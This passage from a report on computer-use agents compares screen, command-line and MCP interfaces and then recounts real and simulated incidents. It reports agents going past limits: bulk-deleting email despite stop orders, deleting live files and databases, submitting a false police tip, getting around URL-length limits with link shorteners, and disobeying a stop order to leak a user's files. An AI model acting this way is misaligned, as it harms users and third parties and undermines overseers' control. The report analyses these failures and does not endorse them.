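The scores differed by at most four points, and each interface did better on two of the tasks. This is good evidence that clicking itself does little to reduce a current model's accuracy, but weaker evidence about office work. The researchers designed these screens for agents, with few controls, whereas an old payroll program may have a setting three menus deep. The hard part was also probably understanding a room or a video, which is equally hard with either interface. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that screen agents could become general-purpose agents, including in the physical world, so this result favors their argument.

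### What counts as an API or a CLI

The studies disagree partly because they use the same words for different things. Zhang and colleagues define an API agent as one that chooses from any predefined set of functions, which would include MCP tools. The CLI in the 440-task study is a fixed set of commands for each desktop program, while Bechard and colleagues tested an open terminal. The table shows how the comparison changes with the text interface.

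| Study | What the agent used instead of the screen | Screen success minus text success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Incomplete commands for desktop programs | +10.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same commands, repaired using the verifiers | −10.2 |
| Bechard and colleagues | An open terminal with access to APIs | −8.6 to +1.2 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Functions that match the screen's controls | −4.0 to +1.4 |

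The two rows from Zhou and colleagues cover the same tasks, programs and models, and differ only in the quality of the commands. That difference moved the result by 21 points and changed whether agents did better through the screen or through commands.

Unequal prompts can also distort a comparison. *ASIL* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent a structured description of a program's state and lets it request actions by their meaning instead of by clicking. Its benchmark compares this interface with a GUI on 380 tasks, using the same evaluator for both. However, only the prompts for the structured interface included hints about what the evaluator would check, so the paper says that its main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

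Even two text interfaces can produce different results. In *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same business tools either as MCP calls or as typed commands. They generated each command from the matching MCP tool's definition, so the two sets had the same capabilities. The 50 tasks usually needed 50 to 100 tool calls each.

On tasks that required searching through large amounts of data, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 17.7% of the time with typed commands and 8.5% with MCP. On lighter tasks with precise lookups and updates, it did better with MCP, at about 11.8% compared with 7.3%. For the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the choice of interface made little difference. The costs that Hou and colleagues report per run and per solved task imply success rates between 14% and 16.5% for all four combinations of model and interface.

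Typed commands helped the weaker models, which had more trouble forming correct requests, perhaps because a command line encourages an agent to try something small, read the output and adjust. When GPT-5.4 used MCP, turning on its reasoning cut its rate of badly constructed queries from 36% to 16%, leaving fewer errors for a different interface to prevent.

When the models had both interfaces, they almost always chose MCP over commands. It worked better when the developers decided in advance, assigning commands to broad searches and MCP to precise reads and changes.

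### How each route fails

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 randomly chosen failures from the best agent on each route and assigned each one a main cause.

Of the command agent's failures, 75 came from skills that lacked a necessary operation or didn't work as documented. In one task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a FreeCAD file. The skill it used tried to read the file as if it were in the skill's own format and crashed. The agent found no other suitable command and reported that the task was impossible.

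Other failures involved details that a GUI fills in automatically. When a person adds a sphere in FreeCAD and labels it "Planet", the object's internal name remains "Sphere". The command agent created an object with the internal name "Planet", and the verifier rejected it. The instruction hadn't mentioned internal names, so a user might well have been satisfied with the result. In another case, the agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, but the skill offered no access to that preference. The agent chose a setting with a plausible name, but Audacity stored the real one elsewhere.

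The screen agent's failures were quite different. In 31 of its 80 failures, it couldn't find the right menu, tab or control, or used the wrong one. In the other 49, it could navigate the interface but didn't complete the procedure correctly, for example because it did things in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too soon.

One agent that stopped too soon had to add three labels to a recording in Audacity and export them as a text file. It placed the labels at the right times, used the export window and declared the task finished, but the text file didn't exist. The screens had looked plausible, and the agent never checked the folder. Zhou and colleagues counted cases like this under one of the two larger causes, so their figures don't show how often an agent fails only because it didn't check.

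Zhou and colleagues tested whether screen agents fail because they don't know a program's procedures. On 176 tasks, they added written directions, such as which menu to open and which key combination saves the file. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The directions evidently saved the agent some searching, but most of its failures had other causes, such as clicking the wrong element or losing track of what it had already done.

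### Changes that the model misreads

To keep track of its work, a screen agent has to recognise what has changed since the last screenshot. Some important changes are almost invisible, such as the single character in the title bar that may distinguish a saved document from an unsaved one. Other changes are obvious but irrelevant, such as a notification that happens to appear just after a click.

In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested this ability separately from the rest of an agent's work. They recorded people doing office tasks on Linux and logged every click and keystroke. Eight models then answered questions about the screenshots.

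In one test, a model saw the screen before and after a person took a single action and had to identify the action. The table shows the best F1 score for each kind of action. F1 combines how often the model was right when it named that action with the share of real cases it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Action | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 |
| Typing text | 0.95 |
| Drag | 0.76 |
| Scroll | 0.70 |
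| Key command | 0.66 |

Key commands such as Ctrl+S were the hardest. Even the best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases.

In the other test, the models had to put three screenshots from a recording in chronological order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the models weren't told which. This imitates an agent that has mixed up two similar windows or two versions of a file. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best scores, getting 65.1% of the ordinary sets and 65.7% of the mixed sets entirely correct. Random guessing would get 8.3%.

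Claude Opus 4.8 identified the screenshot that didn't belong to the task in 97.1% of the mixed sets, but it got only 51.4% of those sets entirely right. When it did identify that screenshot, it put the two remaining ones in the correct order about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Working agents may have higher or lower error rates than these percentages. An agent knows what action it has just requested and receives its screenshots in order, which makes its job easier than the test. In other ways, the test is easier than real work. Human reviewers removed 43% of the candidate before-and-after pairs, mostly because they couldn't tell with confidence which action had caused the change, but a working agent meets such pairs too. The scores also count the best of several attempts.

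Pillai and colleagues point out that an agent can misread a change and still finish its task, if the mistake doesn't affect a later decision. A benchmark that checks only the final state will miss this weakness until it makes a task fail.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Zhang and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing a task of $n$ steps is then

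$$P = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 50$, this gives about 61%. An agent that could do the same task with ten equally reliable commands would succeed about 90% of the time. By this calculation, the route with fewer steps is more likely to succeed even if each step is no more reliable.

The calculation is too pessimistic because agents can correct many of their errors, such as a click that missed a menu. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any harm. Then

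$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\big)^n$$

Over the same 50 steps, the chance of success rises to 78% if the agent repairs half its errors and to 90% if it repairs four fifths of them. Repairs take extra steps, so an agent that recovers well may be slow but still reliable.

Errors also tend to cluster, because some programs and tasks are much harder than others. If half the tasks cause no errors and the other half have a 98% success rate per step, the average per step is still 99%. But 68% of the tasks succeed instead of 61%, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would often have failed anyway.

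Hou and colleagues found that with typed commands, GPT-5.5 made more failed calls than Opus but ended with better results, because many of the failures were recoverable. A failed command often returns an explanation, like the calendar's message about an empty time range. A screen may give no such message, for example when an agent drags a meeting to a time half an hour too late. The share of errors that an agent repairs therefore depends on the interface as well as the model, and it is lowest for mistakes that look like success. An agent can't repair some mistakes even when it notices them, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

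On the longest tasks, the interface seems to matter less than how well the agent understands and keeps track of the task. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and Xiong, 2026) found that basic control of the GUI was rarely the problem. Hou and colleagues found that the remaining failures of newer models that used only text came mostly from incomplete searches and faulty reasoning. An agent that forgets an attendee is away on Thursday will move the meeting to the wrong day whether it drags the event or calls the API.

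## What do built-in toolkits change?

Most of the comparisons so far gave an agent only one way to act, such as through a screen or a fixed set of commands. Commercial agents now usually come with a built-in toolkit of several general tools: a shell, a place to run code, a file editor, web search, a browser and some form of memory. The table lists the main Claude tools in Anthropic's *Tool reference*.

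| Tool | Use | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and web fetch | Find pages and read them | Anthropic |
| Code execution | Run scripts in an isolated environment | Anthropic |
| Bash | Run shell commands | The developer |
| Text editor | View and change files | The developer |
| Memory | Keep notes for later | The developer |
| Browser use | Operate web pages | The developer |
| Computer use | Operate a whole desktop | The developer |

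When the developer runs a built-in tool, Anthropic supplies only the tool's definition, and the developer still has to provide the shell, files or browser, as with a custom tool. But Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact definitions. Anthropic says that Claude therefore calls the tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with a custom tool for the same job, but gives no figures. Tools can also be matched to particular models. The text editor, for example, has one version for Claude 4 and later models and another for older ones.

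A built-in toolkit doesn't replace the tools that developers write. The vast majority of Claude's tool calls still go to developers' tools, since no general toolkit includes, for example, a particular company's order database.

### SWE-agent and the plain shell

Before companies trained models on fixed toolkits, researchers tried fitting the tools to the model. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new kind of user with their own needs. A person skips irrelevant lines on a screen, but a model has to process every line, and the distraction can make its work worse. The researchers left GPT-4 Turbo unchanged and built what they called an agent-computer interface on top of the Linux shell.

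The interface had a few simple commands. If a search found more than 50 results, the software returned none and suggested a narrower query. The file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and immediately displayed the new version. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the software discarded it and reported the error. The software also shortened results from before the last five steps to one line each.

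The main test of the design used 300 bug fixes from real Python projects. A fix counted if the project's tests passed afterwards.

| Version | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| Without a worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| Without the search commands | 15.7 |
| With the full history kept | 15.0 |
| With whole files shown | 12.7 |
| With search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
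| Plain shell only | 11.0 |
| Without the edit command | 10.3 |

Removing only the edit command eliminated the advantage over the plain shell. Agents did worse with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as code editors do for people, than with no search commands. They kept going to the next match until they had gone through every one, which used up their budget or their context window.

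SWE-agent's gain over the shell agent is 7 points when both have a worked example in their prompts, and 9 points when neither does. The paper's introduction gives a gain of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent with an example to the shell agent without one, which fixed 7.3% of issues.

Later work partly reversed the design. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only Bash, the standard Linux shell. Newer models probably need less help with a shell because their training includes so much shell work. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes agent-computer interfaces as transitional and argues that software makers should redesign their programs so that machines can call them directly. For now, Claude's toolkit includes both a plain shell and a separate tool for editing, the task SWE-agent's interface helped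 with most.

### One script instead of many calls

A tool that runs code can do the work of many narrower tools. Anthropic gives the example of finding out which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget last quarter. There are three tools, which list the team, fetch one person's expenses, and look up the budget for a job level. With separate calls, between 1,000 and 2,000 expense lines enter the model's context, and the model has to add them up itself. Alternatively, it can write a script like this one, shortened from Anthropic's:

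```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    budget = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
        over.append((person["name"], spent))
print(over)
```

Anthropic turns each tool definition into a Python function that the script can call. When the script calls one, it pauses, and the developer's program receives an ordinary tool request. The result goes back to the script instead of the model. When the script finishes, the model reads only what the script printed, which here is two or three names.

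Anthropic says putting 20 calls in one script saves at least 19 runs of the model. That holds if the model would otherwise make one call per run. But the model can also request all 20 expense reports in a single output, and then the ordinary method takes about three runs and the script takes two. The script reduces how much the model has to read more dependably than it reduces the number of runs.

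Scripts also save the model from copying data between tools. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent has to attach the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive to a record in Salesforce, a customer database. With separate calls, the model reads the whole transcript in the first call's result and then writes it out again as an argument to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors. A script passes the transcript between the tools in a variable. The harness can also replace customers' email addresses with placeholders before any output reaches the model, and restore the real addresses when the next tool needs them.

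That article reports a cut from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%. This is an illustration, not an average, and the saving comes from loading only the tool definitions the task needs, which tool search also does. Anthropic's average for complex research tasks is a better guide. Calling tools from scripts cut token use on those tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy also rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

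The drawback is that the model has to write the script before it sees the data. The script above, like Anthropic's original, adds up all of a person's expenses and compares the total with the travel limit. If the expense tool also returned software subscriptions, the script would name the wrong people, and the model would never see the lines that reveal the mistake. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends scripts when the steps are predictable and code can condense the results. It recommends separate calls when each result should influence what the model does next, as in an open-ended search.

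### Operating a screen with code

The same idea works for software without an API. OpenAI recommends giving GPT-6 Astra one function that takes a piece of code as its only argument. The harness runs the code in an isolated desktop or browser. On a desktop, the code uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse, presses keys and takes screenshots. In a browser, it uses Playwright.

The model normally starts with a screenshot. It then writes a script for a short group of actions and ends the script with another screenshot, so that it can check the result before continuing. In the old payroll program, for instance, a script could enter the same hours for four employees:

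```python
for y in [312, 340, 368, 396]:   # rows in the last screenshot
    pyautogui.click(640, y)
    pyautogui.write("37.5")
    pyautogui.press("enter")
display(pyautogui.screenshot())
```

The model ran once for all twelve inputs. It found the rows by looking at the screen, and the code repeated the actions. As with any batch, an unexpected window could still misdirect the later inputs, so it is safer to keep batches short, as OpenAI advises.

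Playwright joins the two kinds of control more closely, because a script can use the page's structure as well as its appearance. It can find the "Hours" field by its label, fill it in without coordinates, and compare the total on the page with the expected one. If the page draws some content as a picture with no labelled elements, the same script can click at a point the model read off a screenshot.

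OpenAI suggests keeping the session open between calls, which preserves logins and open windows and can also preserve variables. For example, one script can collect a list of employee numbers and the next can use it without the model writing it out again. The conversation is stored separately from the machine, so if the browser closes, continuing the conversation doesn't reopen it, and the model may write code for a page that is no longer open.

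OpenAI's older guide, *Computer use*, written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, put structured clicks and keystrokes first and code last of three options. But it already described code as often the better fit for tasks with loops and conditions, and said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 specifically to work this way. OpenAI's advice for GPT-6 Astra puts code first.

In the newest version of its guide, OpenAI directs most developers to ready-made toolsets, in which a small program called a driver carries out only the actions the developer has allowed. OpenAI still recommends code for GPT-6 Astra, but now only to developers who manage the tool loop themselves, and its examples with the newer GPT-6.2 models use the toolsets. It argues for code on grounds of speed, token use and flexibility, but its guides give no success rates.

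Anthropic lets Claude use both a page's structure and screenshots of it without writing code. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes 27 actions, plus four that a developer can switch on. One action returns the page as text with a label on each element, such as "ref_4" for the search button. Claude can then click ref_4 even if the button has since moved. For maps, video and other content without labelled elements, Claude uses screenshots and coordinates. Scripts can't call any of these actions or those of the computer use tool, but a developer can provide a shell alongside them, as Anthropic does in its introductory example.

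### Skills and commands made for agents

An agent that has to work out the payroll program again every month wastes time and may do it differently each time. A skill stores the procedure. In Anthropic's version, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and any scripts or other material the task needs. Agents can also write skills by saving a working script with a description for use in later tasks.

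Some developers also design command-line programs for agents. Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, quoted by Willison (2026), says that such programs matter most for cheap models. An agent that uses a raw API has to fetch long results page by page, slow down when the service limits its requests, and recognise a failed login. A command can handle all of this in ordinary code. Daer says that small models such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 can then succeed reliably, while only expensive models can manage the raw API, and they need a lot of reasoning to do so. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits Hou and colleagues' finding that typed commands helped weaker models more than newer ones.

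Commands can also replace other connections. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's article, Willison (2025) reports that he stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and libraries such as Playwright did the same work more effectively.

Skills and commands cover only the operations that someone anticipated. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, coverage was only 37.6% for the original skills. An agent confined to a skill that lacks an operation it needs has to give up or use the screen.

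Unclear or conflicting instructions in a skill can also cause trouble. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that they may make GPT-6 Astra stop early, and that this model is more sensitive to instructions in skill files than earlier models were. For example, if a payroll skill says to confirm every change and the user has asked for forty changes without interruption, the agent may stop at the first. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit these files, and suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence.

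### How products choose a route

An agent with all these tools needs an order in which to try them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, tries a connector first, then a browser and finally the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* justifies this order by speed and reliability, because fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, tries the shell after an MCP server and before the browser. Anthropic calls screen control the "broadest and slowest" option in Claude Code.

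The order makes sense when the connector offers the operation the task needs. If it doesn't, the agent has to notice that and move on to the next option instead of using a tool that almost fits. Hou and colleagues' tests with MCP and typed commands showed that models don't always make this choice well.

Moving to the next route can also give the agent more power than the first. The owner of a mail service may have deliberately left sending out of its connector. But the service's website has a "Send" button, so an agent that switches to a browser where the user is logged in can get around the restriction without intending to. How much access the agent gains depends on which browser it uses. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a separate browser that starts without the user's logins. Users can copy logins into it site by site, but it leaves out banking, email and single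 sign-on sites unless the user includes them. The older browser extension works in the user's own Chrome, with any accounts already logged in there.

### Why general code is hard to restrict

Suppose a company wants its agent to email only the three people in the budget meeting. If the agent has a send_email tool, the harness can compare the addresses in each call with a list. With an open shell, the agent could send the same message through Gmail's API, a mail program or a web form, and its script can assemble an address from pieces that a filter wouldn't recognise. To enforce the rule then, the company has to control what the script can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox.

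OpenAI's newest examples show how narrowly a single-purpose tool can restrict what an agent does. In one, the agent opens the details of a parcel on a web page. The driver accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside the outline of one control, and it checks the outline again just before clicking in case the page has changed. In another, the agent makes a visitor badge, and the driver accepts only the name Mira. Each rule takes a few lines of code. Enforcing an equivalent rule on the function that runs PyAutoGUI scripts would require working out what a script will do before it runs.

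Software makers therefore tend to treat running code as a separate permission. Nous Research's Hermes agent has a browser tool that runs model-written Python on the user's machine, but the tool is available only in sessions that already have terminal access. Playwright's *Code Execution* describes one agent tool that runs JavaScript inside the web page and another, whose name ends in "unsafe", that runs it in the server process controlling the browser. Anthropic's browser toolset can also run JavaScript in a page, but only if the developer enables it.

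An agent can run code without having broad access to a computer or network. OpenAI's programmatic tool calling runs scripts in an environment without direct network access, a general file system or the ability to start other programs. A script can loop, sort and compare, but it can affect the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled for it. The developer's program can check each tool call, and if an MCP tool requires approval, the script can pause until someone approves the call.

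Even so, OpenAI advises against using scripts by default for actions that change something or need approval, because separate calls keep it clear what the user has authorised. Checks on a tool's arguments are also slightly weaker inside a script. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow strict schema enforcement on a developer's tool that scripts can call, so the application has to validate the arguments itself.

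Scripts also call for caution because rerunning one after a crash can repeat actions it had already completed. Suppose a script moves twelve meetings and emails the attendees after each move. If it crashes at the ninth meeting, running it again from the start sends the attendees of the first eight a second email.

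## What goes wrong with access to email, calendars and files when nobody attacks?

An agent with access to email, calendars and files may only cause a nuisance, such as a duplicate email about a moved meeting, but the same permissions allow much worse mistakes. The damage depends on whether the agent can read, change or send data.

| Access | What the agent can do | Who else it affects | Can the user undo it? |
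|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | See years of messages, including login codes | Everyone who wrote to the user | No |
| Delete or archive email | Empty the inbox | Anyone waiting for a reply | Usually, until the service empties the trash |
| Send email | Write to anyone in the user's name | Recipients and anyone the message mentions | No |
| Read a calendar | See where the user will be, and with whom | Other attendees | No |
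| Change a calendar | Move or cancel events, add or remove guests | Guests | Mostly, but not the notices already sent |
| Read files | See contracts, medical letters, saved passwords | People named in the files | No |
| Change or delete files | Overwrite or erase work | Anyone who relies on the files | Only with another copy |
| Share files | Open private files to other people | People named in the files | Only if nobody has copied them yet |
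| See the screen | Read whatever is visible | Anyone whose details are on it | No |

Nobody can undo an agent's reading of private data, although read access looks like the safest permission because it doesn't change the account. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the harness sends whatever the agent reads to the company that runs the model. Private details are then in the model's context alongside the rest of the task, and any of them can end up in the next message the agent writes.

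An agent can disclose private information even when every tool call fits its schema and succeeds. Suppose a budget meeting has to move because the user will be at a hospital on Tuesday afternoon. An agent that has read the whole calendar might give that reason in its note to the three colleagues attending.

### What an inbox and a screen give away

Most websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link or code sent to the email address on file, so anyone who can read that inbox can often take over the account. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of Descope, a company that sells identity security, warns that an agent with access to email could reset the passwords for a user's bank and shopping accounts. He doesn't describe a case where this has happened.

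An agent that can read a user's email can get a password reset code if it also has a way to request one, such as a browser. If such an agent can't log in to a travel site, it might click "Forgot password?" as the obvious next step. The user would find out when the old password stopped working. Accounts that also require a code from the user's phone are harder to get into this way.

A screenshot contains more information than the task requires. When the agent searched for "budget" through the calendar's API, it received one event. A screenshot of the same week includes every other appointment, the titles of the open browser tabs, part of a letter in the window behind, and the first line of any chat message that pops up. All of this goes to the model unless the harness crops the picture. The scopes on an access token don't prevent this, because they limit what a service returns to a program,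 not what appears on the screen.

The incidents below did not involve an attacker. Prompt injection, in which text in a message or document redirects the agent, is an additional danger. The incidents have at least four causes: an agent can lose an instruction, carry out a sensible plan wrongly, read its task too broadly, or knowingly go past a limit.

### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent access to her main email account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that gives a model broad permissions and tools for personal use. Yue asked it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done this job on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble.

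This time it started trashing and archiving emails in bulk. Yue told it twice from her phone to stop, but it kept going. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she then had to run to the Mac mini that the agent was working on. She stopped it by ending every process there. By then it had removed hundreds of messages from the inbox. She could probably recover most of them, because the account was on Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archived ones indefinitely.

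According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. This is plausible, because a summary of a long session can easily keep the goal (clean up the inbox) and drop the condition (ask first). It would also explain why the same request had worked on a small inbox, which never filled the context window.

But this explanation is Yue's inference, and two details don't fully fit it. OpenClaw agents also read standing instructions from text files, and she had deleted every line she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She said she might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured this part out yet.

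Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes screenshots in which Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model writes such a confession after the event, from the transcript and the user's complaint. Yue's question had just put the instruction back into the context, so the model could have written the same reply whether or not the instruction had been lost earlier. The summary that the harness wrote during compaction would be much better evidence, but neither outlet reports its text.

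Compaction also doesn't explain why the messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. They were sent after the compaction, so it couldn't have removed them. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current series of actions, or the model may have received them and carried on. Ending the processes worked because it shut down the harness.

The agent apologised, promised it wouldn't happen again, and said it had written a rule about approval into its memory file. That rule should survive compaction if the harness loads the file into every prompt. But like the original instruction, it is only text, and it works only if the model follows it.

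### Deleting the wrong files

An agent can also have an instruction in its context, try to follow it, and still do the damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported on 25 September 2026 that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project. The details below come only from the developer, who described the incident in a Reddit post and later deleted the post.

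The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software that analyses historical prices of stock options. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working originals alone. Ten jobs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project with a fresh one, so it began by deleting the old copy.

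The test copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look like any other but lead to a different folder on the same computer. These led back to the live files. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python script for the deletion and included a guard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The guard didn't cover junctions, so the script followed them and deleted 55,550 files, when only the 7,332 in the test copy were meant to be deleted.

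The agent apparently remembered to leave the originals alone, since it wrote the guard to keep the script out of linked folders. It made a technical mistake that a human programmer could also make, but the script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to read along and stop it.

The deletion also destroyed most of the project's local history. Git, the program developers use to keep past versions of files, stores those versions in a folder inside the project. The script emptied the parts of that folder that held the files' contents, so Git could no longer restore them, although an index of 7,221 file names survived. Reddit users were unsympathetic because the developer apparently had no copy on another machine.

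OpenAI's agent has made a similar mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. On many systems, the variable $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to set $HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux says this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions.

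Deletion was a legitimate part of the work in both cases, but the agents deleted things in the wrong location. An instruction never to delete anything would have prevented the damage, but it would also have kept the agents from cleaning up after themselves.

Mistakes of this kind also affect people who have never used the agent. In Scripting News' *The real AI security issue* (2026), a developer describes how, in mid-August, Claude Code rewrote files in a public folder that all of the developer's projects load. This took the websites down, and users complained. The developer believes the model can hallucinate about its limits as it does about facts, and wrongly conclude that it is allowed to do something.

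In this incident the agent damaged files that were already public. The developer worries more that an agent that handles both private and public files can make a private one public. That would be much harder to notice than a broken website, which people complain about within hours, because a private file in a public folder causes no error. Strangers may have copied it long before the owner looks.

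### What the instructions left open

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips, which Claude filled in and submitted.

Claude wrote in the tip that the sender remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank.

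The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report on the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. On a narrow reading, Claude broke no rule unless a false tip counts as destructive. A person with the same list would still have known not to send the police invented evidence, and whoever wrote the list presumably relied on that.

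Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change this view. If Anthropic is right, Claude treated a live police form as part of an exercise.

The tip did little damage. It never reached investigators, and police found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. But nobody noticed it for over two months, until Anthropic found it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic had started reviewing old transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Without that review, the tip might never have been discovered.

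In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted forms, even though its instructions this time told it to stop before the final submission. It did so several times because it wrongly predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. The limit was clear, so this was a wrong action rather than a broad reading of the instructions. Agents that work through a screen often face this problem, since a button marked "Continue" may open a summary on one website and submit the form on another.

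Requests about calendars and email are just as ambiguous. An agent asked to clear Thursday afternoon could decline the invitations, move the meetings or delete them. Deleting a meeting that the user organised cancels it for everyone. The user probably had one of these options in mind and didn't think to mention the others.

### Going past a known limit

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the false tip, sorts the cases into four categories and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Most are examples of what the company calls "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) defines this as Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given and should stop.

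Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its page-fetching tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 got around the limit with free link-shortening services. While working on a statistics task for an Anthropic researcher, Mythos 5 also queried a state agency's paid database without paying. It used a token that the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor.

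Shortening the addresses is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because a model has little reason to use a link shortener until it has run into the limit. It is less clear whether using the token was a misunderstanding, since the website gave it to everybody. Neither case involved anyone's inbox, but an agent with the same tendency and access to a user's email has more ways around an obstacle, including any password that someone once sent by email.

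Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes emails that the model sent without permission, as NDTV reported. According to Upstox, this happened during pilot use inside Anthropic. The model rarely sent such emails, and did so to complete its tasks. It knowingly overreached if someone had told it to ask before sending, but if nobody had mentioned email, it read the task too broadly.

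An incident from April 2026 is just as hard to classify. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with one API call, in nine seconds. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, had a key to PocketOS's account with Railway, a hosting company. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent had run into a mismatch between credentials during routine work and misread a command to clean up unused resources. If so, it deleted the data because it interpreted a task too broadly.

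The agent gave a different explanation, which Crane published. It wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, that it had decided to do so to fix the mismatch, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test system. By this account, the agent overreached and also got the facts wrong. As with OpenClaw, it confessed afterward, in reply to an accusation. The rule it admitted breaking is also narrower than the agent implied. It banned destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and deleting a database through Railway's API isn't a Git command.

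The clearest example of an agent knowingly overstepping its authority comes from a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models work on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his startup. Marcus asks the agent to tell investors that $180,000 is left to distribute. The files show that the accounts held about $217,000, that $35,000 went to Marcus personally as a "consulting fee", and that investors weren't supposed to hear the higher figure.

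In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice as asked and then found these records. It passed facts from them over Slack to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to the investors to warn them not to rely on the notice.

This agent disobeyed a clear order to stop, for reasons that many people would sympathise with. Lynch and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the agent disclosed private information that it couldn't take back and would have seriously harmed an innocent person if it had been wrong about the fraud. They would prefer the agent to refuse any further help. Marcus, the user, had given the agent his files so that it could write some emails. When it used them against him, his private data leaked without an outside attacker.

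### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

These cases show what can happen, but they don't show how often. A failure rate is a fraction:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions}}{\text{tasks in which the agent could have caused that harm}}$$

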